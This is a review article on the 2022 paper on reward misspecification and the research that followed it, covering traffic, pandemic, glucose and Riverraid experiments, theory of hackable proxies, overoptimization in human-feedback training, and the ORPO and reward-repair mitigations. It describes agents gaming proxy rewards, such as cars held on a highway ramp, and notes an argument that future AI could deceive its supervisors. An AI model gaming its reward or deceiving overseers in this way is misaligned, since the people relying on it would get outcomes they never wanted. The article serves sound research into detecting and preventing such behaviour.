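# Kush Bhatia's reward misspecification paper: reception and influence in alignment research

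## What did the 2022 paper do and find?

In the machine learning paper *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied what happens when designers give a learning agent a slightly wrong goal and the agent then becomes more capable. In four simulated settings, more capable agents often did better at what the designers had asked for but worse at what the designers wanted.

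The experiments use reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many rounds, training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward. The score that captures what the designer wants is the true reward. Designers often cannot compute it, since no sensor can measure whether a city's traffic serves the people in it, for example. They therefore train on a proxy reward, something they can measure. A mismatch between the two is reward misspecification. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the problem in today's language models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. Multiplying every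 score by ten does no harm on this definition, because the ranking stays the same.

Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

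In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 anecdotes of AI systems meeting their stated goals in unintended ways. They argued that writing the goal correctly could matter more as algorithms improve, because given even a slight misspecification, a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this prediction by keeping the wrong goal fixed, making the agent stronger, and measuring both the reward it was given and the reward its designers intended.

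Pan is the first author, Bhatia the second and Steinhardt the last. Pan and colleagues presented an early version as a poster at a 2021 NeurIPS workshop on deep reinforcement learning, posted the full paper on 10 January 2022 and published it that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Bhatia was then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley under Peter Bartlett and Anca Dragan. The *Kush Bhatia* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the resulting thesis, *Learning when Objectives are Hard to Specify*, under 2022. Most of the thesis concerns goals that a system infers from human feedback, and the work on hand-written rewards comes at the end. Bhatia gave a Zoom talk with the same title as the thesis three days after the paper went online. In the abstract of *Learning When Objectives Are Hard to Specify* (2022), Bhatia describes the project as a study of "over optimizing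 a misspecified objective".

### Four environments, nine proxies

Pan and colleagues wrote new reward functions for existing simulators. For traffic they used *Flow* (2017), a framework built on SUMO, which simulates each vehicle separately. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they near the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars. One road layout has an on-ramp feeding a highway, and another has a bottleneck where the number of lanes shrinks.

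The pandemic environment comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies* (2020), which introduced a simulator of individual people moving around a community, where the spread of disease results from their behaviour and government rules. The agent acts as the government. Each day it receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and tightens, loosens or keeps the current stage of social distancing.

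A third environment simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a glucose sensor, while the agent decides every few minutes how much insulin to give. It builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), whose simulator has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Pan and colleagues call the underlying model FDA-approved, which here means that the US regulator accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal testing when engineers develop glucose controllers, according to *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025). The last environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and sees only the pixels on the screen.

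For these environments, Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards and sorted them into three types. In a misweighting, the proxy includes the same considerations as the true reward but gets their relative importance wrong, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little when acceleration stands for carbon emissions. An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as using high average speed instead of short commutes to represent low congestion. A scope misspecification measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets. Researchers still use this classification; *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites it when reviewing the causes of reward hacking.

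| Environment | What the true reward covers | What is wrong with the proxy | Type | True reward fell as models grew? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
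| Traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Health, economic and political costs | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points with smooth movement | Gives smoothness too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
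| Riverraid | Game score | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Cost of treatment to the patient | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell with only one of the four misweighted proxies, but with three of the four ontological proxies and the single scope proxy. Nine hand-picked proxies are far too few to show that wrong weights are the milder error, and how wrong a weight is matters as much as whether it is wrong.

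### The highway merge

The on-ramp example explains the paper best. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy rewards high average speed because faster cars arrive sooner. With smaller networks, the autonomous cars merged onto the highway as a designer would hope, and highway traffic slowed a little to let them in. Larger networks learned to stop the autonomous cars on the ramp so that they never merged.

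Suppose, for illustration, that ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and that merging slows them all to 20 metres per second. If the ramp car stops instead, the other ten can travel at 25. The average speed of all eleven, which is the proxy reward, then rises from 20 to about 22.7 (250 divided by 11). But the true reward falls, because the average commute takes longer. Over one kilometre, each car needs 50 seconds with merging. With the ramp car stopped, ten cars need 40 seconds each, but if the eleventh is still waiting after five minutes, the average is already about 64 seconds (700 divided by 11).

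A stationary car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but it adds to the average commute time with every second. At these speeds, stopping cars raises the average speed as long as fewer than a fifth of the cars are stopped, because 80 percent of 25 is 20. Cars on the highway greatly outnumber cars on the ramp, so the stopped share was well below a fifth. Without a software bug or any misunderstanding of the proxy, the agent had found the policy that scores highest on the proxy among those it could reach.

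### Stronger agents, lower true reward

Pan and colleagues use "optimization power" to mean the range of policies that an agent can effectively search. They raised it mainly by enlarging the neural networks, varying width and depth so that the number of parameters changed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Because a bigger network does not always make a better agent, they also trained for longer in Riverraid and let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, by rounding its chosen value to progressively smaller steps. In the COVID environment, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information about the epidemic.

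As networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies while the proxy reward rose. In four of those five cases, the fall was abrupt and the agent's behaviour changed. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a capability threshold at which behaviour changes in kind and true reward drops sharply. In the clearest example, the cars merge onto the highway until the network passes a certain size, after which they stop. The definition sets no numerical cut-off for "sharply", so applying it takes some judgement. Wherever that line is drawn, an engineer who extrapolated from decent results on small networks would have had no warning of the drop.

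The COVID agent's reward hacking is subtler. Its proxy reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks introduced restrictions earlier, before infections had visibly climbed, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This is excellent policy under the proxy. It counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political cost of restricting people who cannot yet see a reason for it, and how large that cost should be is debatable.

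The glucose case is even more debatable. The proxy was an established medical measure of the risk of dangerous blood sugar levels. Larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who struggles to pay. They priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. Another patient might accept the higher cost in exchange for the lower risk. The "true" reward is the one the experimenters chose as the standard, which makes the gap between proxy and true reward measurable but also open to dispute. In this environment, true reward declined gradually, with no phase transition.

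The other three factors showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Giving the traffic agent finer control lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed roughly level. More COVID testing also left proxy reward roughly unchanged and lowered true reward slightly.

In Riverraid, with a proxy reward that gave smooth flying too little weight, longer training at first improved both the proxy and true rewards, then kept raising the proxy reward while the true reward fell. The paper's summary of its nine proxies still lists this one as not misaligned, most likely because the summary tracks network size, and larger networks did not show the decline. If harm from any form of added capability counts, six of the nine proxies are misaligned.

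Some proxies did no damage, even with larger networks. Two of these penalised acceleration too little in traffic and health costs too little in the pandemic. The oddest proxy was also harmless. It rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the game score rose along with the proxy score. Some agents survived without firing by using a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on, but this did not set the overall trend. A wrong goal therefore leads to reward hacking only if the policies that the proxy favours happen to be bad ones. In the abstract published with the conference, Pan and colleagues wrote that more capable agents "typically" exploit the flaw better, while their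 version revised in February 2022 has "often", which fits the result of five proxies in nine.

### Proxies that looked fine

Pan and colleagues tested whether these proxies were poor ones whose flaws would have shown up in a check against the true reward. For a given network size, they took two snapshots of the policy, one from the first 1 percent of training and one from the point where proxy reward peaked. They ran each snapshot 30 times and computed the correlation between proxy reward and true reward across the runs. A correlation of 1 means the rewards rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

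In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, but hacking still happened. The correlation was lower in the trained snapshot than in the early one, but still high. The paper's most vivid example, the highway merge with speed as the proxy, was the only one with a negative correlation.

A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards across the 30 runs is compatible with reward hacking, because every run uses the same policy and only chance events differ. In the pandemic environment, both rewards would be high in a run where the virus happens to spread slowly and low in an unlucky run, which is enough to produce a positive correlation. Training replaces the policy, and a new policy that always restricts early can raise the proxy and lower the true reward on every run without changing the correlation within each set of runs. So a designer who validates a proxy on the behaviour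 of today's system has learned little about how the proxy will rank the behaviour of a stronger one.

### Polynomaly

Trend lines and correlations can fail to reveal a bad policy, and the true reward may be unavailable outside a simulator. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a set of unknown policies and a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible. It must identify which of the unknown policies are problematic without access to their true reward. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, since those had mostly behaved well.

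The test set came from the traffic and COVID environments and held between 10 and 23 policies per task. One of the authors labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and dropped the ambiguous ones. The labels are therefore relative to the other policies and don't reflect a fixed standard of harm.

The baseline detectors treat a policy as suspicious if it acts very differently from the trusted one. At each step of a run, they measure the distance between the two policies' probability distributions over actions, using one of two standard measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. Both are zero when the distributions match and grow as they diverge. The detectors then reduce these distances to a single score, either their average or the difference between the largest and the smallest.

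Pan and colleagues graded the detectors mainly by AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect detector gives 100. Every baseline fell below 60 percent on at least one task, and the detector that did best on one task was often not the best on another. The figures are also coarse, because ten policies split evenly give only 25 pairs to compare, and each pair changes the result by four percentage points.

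The weakness probably lies more in the idea of comparing a policy with a trusted one than in the choice of distance measure. The trusted policies were deliberately mediocre, so a policy can differ from them because it is better. A policy can also match the trusted one almost everywhere and differ only at the few moments that decide the outcome, such as the approach to a merge.

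## How did work on Goodhart's law, surveys and studies of human feedback use it?

Researchers have cited *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* as one of many examples of reward hacking, as evidence that the problem worsens with capability, and as an experimental result that theory should explain. Some leave out that four of the nine proxies caused no misalignment.

### What the citing texts take from it

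Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the most exact account in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They describe the reward misspecification paper as the first peer-reviewed work specifically about reward hacking, note that it is purely empirical, and report that hacking occurred in five of nine settings. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write that "most" of the proxies led to hacking, which is accurate, though the majority was narrow.

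Skalse and colleagues are less precise about sudden drops. They draw a curve in which the proxy and true rewards both climb during training until the true reward collapses, and they cite Pan and colleagues for similar plots. But the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues reported in 2022 were between separately trained networks of different sizes. Their one plot over training time, from Riverraid, shows true reward rising and later declining, and they did not call that a phase transition. Someone measuring true reward could catch a collapse during training and go back to an earlier version of the model, whereas a collapse between sizes appears in the next, larger model.

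Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the paper as evidence about capability. They argue that future general-purpose AI could learn to deceive its supervisors if developers train it as they train today's models. They cite Pan and colleagues for the definition of a misspecified reward and for the claim that specifying rewards correctly gets harder as policies become better at hacking. The 2022 experiments measured only what stronger agents do with a bad reward, not how hard it is to write a good one. Pan and colleagues inferred that designers "will likely need to take greater care", and Ngo and colleagues repeat the inference but leave out the "likely" and the four harmless proxies. Their argument needs only some flaws to become exploitable, so the omissions don't undermine it, but they do make the evidence look more uniform than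 it is.

Other citations are brief. In their 2022 study of human feedback, Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the paper one sentence, noting that it reports phase transitions "in some settings". *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits an older set of small grid-based safety tests, includes Bhatia's paper in its reference list.

Surveys of language models consider a different kind of proxy from the nine in the 2022 paper, which were all formulas that the researchers wrote by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list as an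 advantage of RLHF that it can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written proxies. But they also note that, unlike with a hand-written proxy, a system can gain reward by misleading people, because the reward model learns what people approve of. They class this as a fundamental limitation that no refinement of RLHF would remove. One study they cite found that people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. RLHF could therefore be more or less prone to reward hacking than the 2022 results suggest.

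*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, traces reward hacking back to traditional reinforcement learning. It also describes a form that the 2022 experiments did not cover, in which a language model can exploit a flawed score by adapting its answers to feedback while in use, without any change to its parameters.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

The 2022 paper established that some flawed proxies do harm and others don't, without a general account of which. Skalse and colleagues approached the question from the other end, by defining what a completely safe proxy would be. Write J for the total reward that a policy earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

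J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that increasing it never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores strictly higher on it and strictly lower on the true reward than another.

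The two-room proxy's safety depends on the owner's exact values and on the robot never acting at random. If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, and another cleans only the attic, 60 percent of the time. The first policy scores 0.5 on the proxy and the second scores 0.6, but on the true reward the first scores 1.5 and the second 0.6.

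Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If an agent may choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A policy's average reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each multiplied by how often it occurs under the policy. Those frequencies make up the policy's occupancy measure, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only near-optimal policies does not help, because that set still allows such changes. A finite list of policies may not, and useful unhackable proxies always exist for such a list as long as at least two of its policies behave differently.

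The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, but the traffic simulator has continuous ones. If the result carries over, all nine of the 2022 proxies were almost certainly hackable, yet four did no damage as networks grew. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if a bad switch exists anywhere, regardless of which policies training will reach. The experiments provide some evidence about which policies training does reach, though only for nine cases.

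Skalse and colleagues warn that a simple behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward may appear early and lead people to trust the proxy, before further optimisation replaces that behaviour. Polite merging in the highway task was such a behaviour, and the smaller networks never progressed past it.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Skalse and colleagues measured how often optimising a flawed proxy backfires. Their artificial environments were grids, a grid with a cliff the agent can slip off, branching trees, and random worlds of up to 512 states, all small enough to solve with a standard planning algorithm, without neural networks. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended it step by step into the other to get ten proxies at increasing distance from the true reward. They then calculated the agent's policy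 under rising optimisation pressure, from nearly random behaviour to the best policy for the proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward first rose and then fell, as Goodhart's law predicts, in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, counting even slight falls. This figure can't be compared directly with the five in nine that Pan and colleagues reported in 2022, because Karwowski and colleagues drew their proxies at random, while Pan and colleagues chose theirs to resemble plausible mistakes. Neither figure measures how often the rewards that engineers actually write go wrong.

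Their explanation uses the same geometry of occupancy measures, which a simplified example can illustrate. Each possible behaviour is a point in a square with sides of length 1, where x is the distance across and y the distance up. The true reward is 2y − x and the proxy is 2y + x, so both rise with y, but as x increases the proxy rises and the true reward falls. An agent starting at (0.2, 0.2) has a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.2. The proxy rises fastest if the agent moves two steps up for every step across, which takes it to the top edge at (0.6, 1), where the proxy reward is 2.6 and the true reward is 1.4. Since y can't increase any further, the agent can then raise the proxy only by moving right. When it reaches the corner at (1, 1), the proxy reward has risen to 3 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

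In a real environment, the square becomes a many-sided shape containing every achievable occupancy measure, and its corners come from deterministic policies. Optimizing the proxy traces a path that turns whenever it meets a new face of the shape, and the true reward can start to fall at any turn. It falls when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. In the square, these angles are about 53 and 27 degrees. If the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch of the path improves both, so early progress on the true reward is weak evidence that a proxy is sound.

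The same picture gives a rule for when to stop training. If the designer is sure that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, training should end once the gain in proxy reward, per unit of change in the occupancy measure, falls below sin θ times the unobstructed gain. In the square, the unobstructed gain is about 2.24 and the gain along the top edge is 1. If θ is 53 degrees, the threshold is about 1.79, so the agent stops at the edge, just before the decline. If θ is 20 degrees, the threshold is about 0.77, so the agent can safely continue.

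The rule prevented every Goodhart drop in the experiments, but it often stops when continuing would have helped, because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle θ. The average loss of reward was 10 to 44 percent, depending on the environment. The median loss was close to zero in the random worlds and above 40 percent in the cliff world. The rule also requires a reliable value for θ and an estimate of the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. A traffic engineer who replaced commute time with average speed without noticing the difference would not have a reliable value for θ.

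The theory offers a mechanism for the 2022 paper's results, though it fits some better than others. It keeps the set of possible behaviours fixed and increases the optimisation pressure, much as longer training did in Riverraid. Enlarging the network changes which behaviours the agent can reach, and the theory doesn't account for that. The blocked on-ramp is only analogous to the slide along the edge that the theory describes.

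### Overoptimization in training from human feedback

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Overoptimization means training so hard against a learned reward model that real quality falls while the predicted score keeps rising. Because collecting enough human judgements to measure real quality is expensive, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its preferences as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Like Pan and colleagues, they could then plot a proxy reward against a true reward that the agent was never given.

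They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To track how far the model had moved from its starting point they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, d. The gold score R then followed simple curves:

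- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how soon the harm overtakes it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero when d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and the decrease was smooth enough for the researchers to predict the peak in advance.

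They attribute the decline mainly to reward models failing on unfamiliar outputs. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. More data or a bigger reward model reduces this kind of error, but wouldn't help with the 2022 proxies, which were exact formulas for the wrong quantity.

One result from Gao and colleagues is in tension with the claim that capability makes hacking worse. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly identical, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. They caution that two sizes are too few to reveal a trend.

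*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curve to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, it found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted again, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple cues such as length. The rise and fall is now taught in lecture slides for a course on RLHF, where Lambert calls it the recurring shape of training runs, in which training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline.

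Capability and training pressure are hard to separate in current systems because developers increase both together. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language models that use software tools. It includes a controlled comparison of sibling models, one of them DeepSeek-V3, to find out whether reinforcement learning itself increases hacking or only accompanies other changes, such as greater capability.

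### Smooth curves and sudden drops

Gao and colleagues could predict where the gold score would peak, while Pan and colleagues warned that extrapolating from trends would miss some failures. The two findings mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gao's curves follow one policy as it moves away from its starting point, or compare reward models of different sizes. Pan and colleagues' 2022 paper found drops in true reward when the policy grew and the proxy stayed the same. Gao's only overlapping test compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and two sizes cannot rule out a threshold at another size.

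The settings also differ in ways that favour gradual change in Gao's language models and jumps in the traffic simulation. A language model's gold score is an average over many unrelated prompts, so even if behaviour switched abruptly on each prompt, the switches would happen at different times and the average would change gradually. Every run of the traffic simulation poses the same problem, so one switch changes the whole score. Gao's models also started as competent language models and moved away from that gradually.

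Gao and colleagues think their smooth curves may fail once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model, and they mention possible "phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper". Their data already contain one threshold, at about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer, and all of them improved when trained on more.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) challenged sudden change in a different way in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that when abilities seem to appear abruptly as language models grow, the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. If a task requires five correct digits in a row and the score is all or nothing, a model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time succeeds on about 3 percent of problems. At 70 percent per digit it succeeds on 17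 percent, and at 90 percent on 59 percent, so steady improvement per digit looks like a sudden leap. If the score is instead the number of wrong digits, it falls in a straight line for the same models, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed leaps appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

Other researchers have disputed how far this goes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exam-style tests with continuous measures and still found a tipping point once the model's prediction error on ordinary text had fallen far enough. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues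 used to detect leaps, because scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four successively larger models would fall below its threshold for a leap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the matter as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some claimed leaps are mirages, and that real ones remain possible.

Their main argument is weak for the highway merge, because the true reward combines commute time and acceleration, which are continuous quantities with no pass mark. The cars' behavior also changes from merging to waiting on the ramp, however it is scored. The choice of score does affect how bad the change looks, because a stranded car's commute time grows with the length of the simulation.

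A slight improvement in an agent's ability to find or carry out the blocking policy can cause a sharp switch of this kind, because an agent trained on average speed adopts whichever policy scores higher. In the 2022 results, though, the proxy reward also rose rapidly at the threshold, which suggests that the two policies' scores were not close and that smaller networks had failed to find the better-scoring one.

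The pandemic case is more open to the objection. Imposing restrictions earlier is a difference of degree, and the agent could act only by moving between five fixed stages of regulation. A small change in how the network processes the test results could trigger a restriction days earlier.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that testing too few large models can make a gradual change look abrupt, and this applies to all four of the 2022 transitions. Each point on those plots is a network of a particular size, so a steep but gradual change between two sizes looks the same as a sudden one. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to train many networks close to the threshold, several at each size, and record how often the cars merge. If that rate fell gradually from 100% to zero, the change in driving would be just as real, but an engineer would have some warning of it.

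## What have studies that reuse its environments shown, and how realistic are they?

Later studies used the 2022 paper's simulators of a highway merge, a pandemic and a diabetes patient to test ways of preventing reward hacking. A method succeeds if an agent trained on the flawed proxy still does well on the true reward. Pan and colleagues had already fitted existing simulators with flawed proxies and true rewards, so later researchers could compare their methods in the same environments. These studies did not train the extra networks that would show whether the drops in true reward were really sudden.

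### Doing worse than the base policy

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan wanted a definition of reward hacking that fits realistic cases. Under the strict definition from Skalse and colleagues, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. A looser definition, which counts any fall in true reward caused by training on the proxy as hacking, would cover rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign flipped.

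They solve this by defining proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, a reference behaviour such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

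This test differs from the one in 2022, when Pan and colleagues compared larger networks with smaller ones. A large network that drove worse than a small one but better than people would have been evidence against the proxy in that test, but it would not be reward hacking under the newer definition. Whether a result counts as reward hacking also depends on the choice of base policy, since almost any result is acceptable when compared with a bad enough one.

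The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which is zero if they visit the same situations and take the same actions equally often, and grows quickly if the new policy favours things the base policy rarely does. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

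true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.5 and the divergence is 4. (The divergence would be 4 if, for example, the policy spent all its time in situations that take up a fifth of the base policy's time, in the same relative proportions.) The square root is then √(0.36 × 4) = 1.2. Subtracting this from the proxy gain leaves 0.3, and dividing by 0.8 gives a guaranteed true gain of at least 0.375. If the divergence were 9, the square root would be 1.8 and the bound would be −0.375, so the policy might still be an improvement, but this would no longer be guaranteed.

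Based on the formula, Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy reward minus a penalty for diverging from the base policy's occupancy measure. Nobody can calculate that divergence directly in a large simulator, so they trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. The agent loses reward wherever the two look different. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

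They compared it with the penalty that developers normally use in RLHF, which measures only how the two policies' choices of action differ in each situation. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in each of the three reused simulators. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
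| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with best action penalty | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with best occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Agents trained on the proxy alone did very badly in all three environments. With the best occupancy penalty, the traffic agent closed 84 percent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. The glucose agent closed 86 percent of the gap, but the pandemic agent closed only 21 percent, and its penalty was based on KL divergence rather than the chi-squared divergence recommended on theoretical grounds.

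The action penalty did nearly as well in traffic but achieved essentially nothing in the other two simulators. The glucose simulator shows why. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but over thousands of steps the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty detects the drift because it depends on where the actions lead.

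These are best-case figures, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. Designers who need a proxy couldn't choose the strength this way, because they can't measure true reward. The occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the action penalties, so an imperfect guess would do less harm. Some versions were still erratic. One occupancy penalty in traffic had a respectable median of −1.34 thousand but a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong.

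### Why the speed proxy changed sign

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, average speed on the highway merge was the only proxy that correlated negatively with true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation for nominally the same proxy. Both results can be right because Pan and colleagues correlated total rewards over whole runs of policies trained on the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues correlated rewards for individual situations and actions under a policy that imitates human drivers.

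Human-like drivers merge, so the average speed depends mostly on congestion. When congestion eases, every car goes faster and arrives sooner, and both rewards improve. But when a policy has learned to hold cars on the ramp, runs in which it holds more cars for longer can have a higher average speed and also longer commutes. Neither paper varied the policy and the unit separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the change of sign.

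An engineer who checked the speed proxy against ordinary traffic would therefore have approved it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that proxies typically arise this way, with a designer imagining normal behaviour and picking a measure that works for it.

### Repairing the proxy

Penalizing an agent for departing from a base policy doesn't fix the flawed proxy reward, and if the base policy is poor, the penalty limits how good the agent can become. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the proxy itself. The method trains an agent on the current proxy, shows a judge pairs of runs, one from that agent and one from a base policy, and asks which is better. It then trains a neural network on the answers to learn a correction, adds the correction to the proxy, and repeats the cycle.

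More than one correction can fit the judge's answers. If the judge prefers a run of ordinary merging to one with a blocked ramp, the correction could raise the reward for ordinary merging or lower it for the blocked ramp. Raising the reward would also reward any mistakes the base policy makes, so the method favours lowering it for the run the judge disliked. The method tries to leave the proxy unchanged where it already agrees with the judge.

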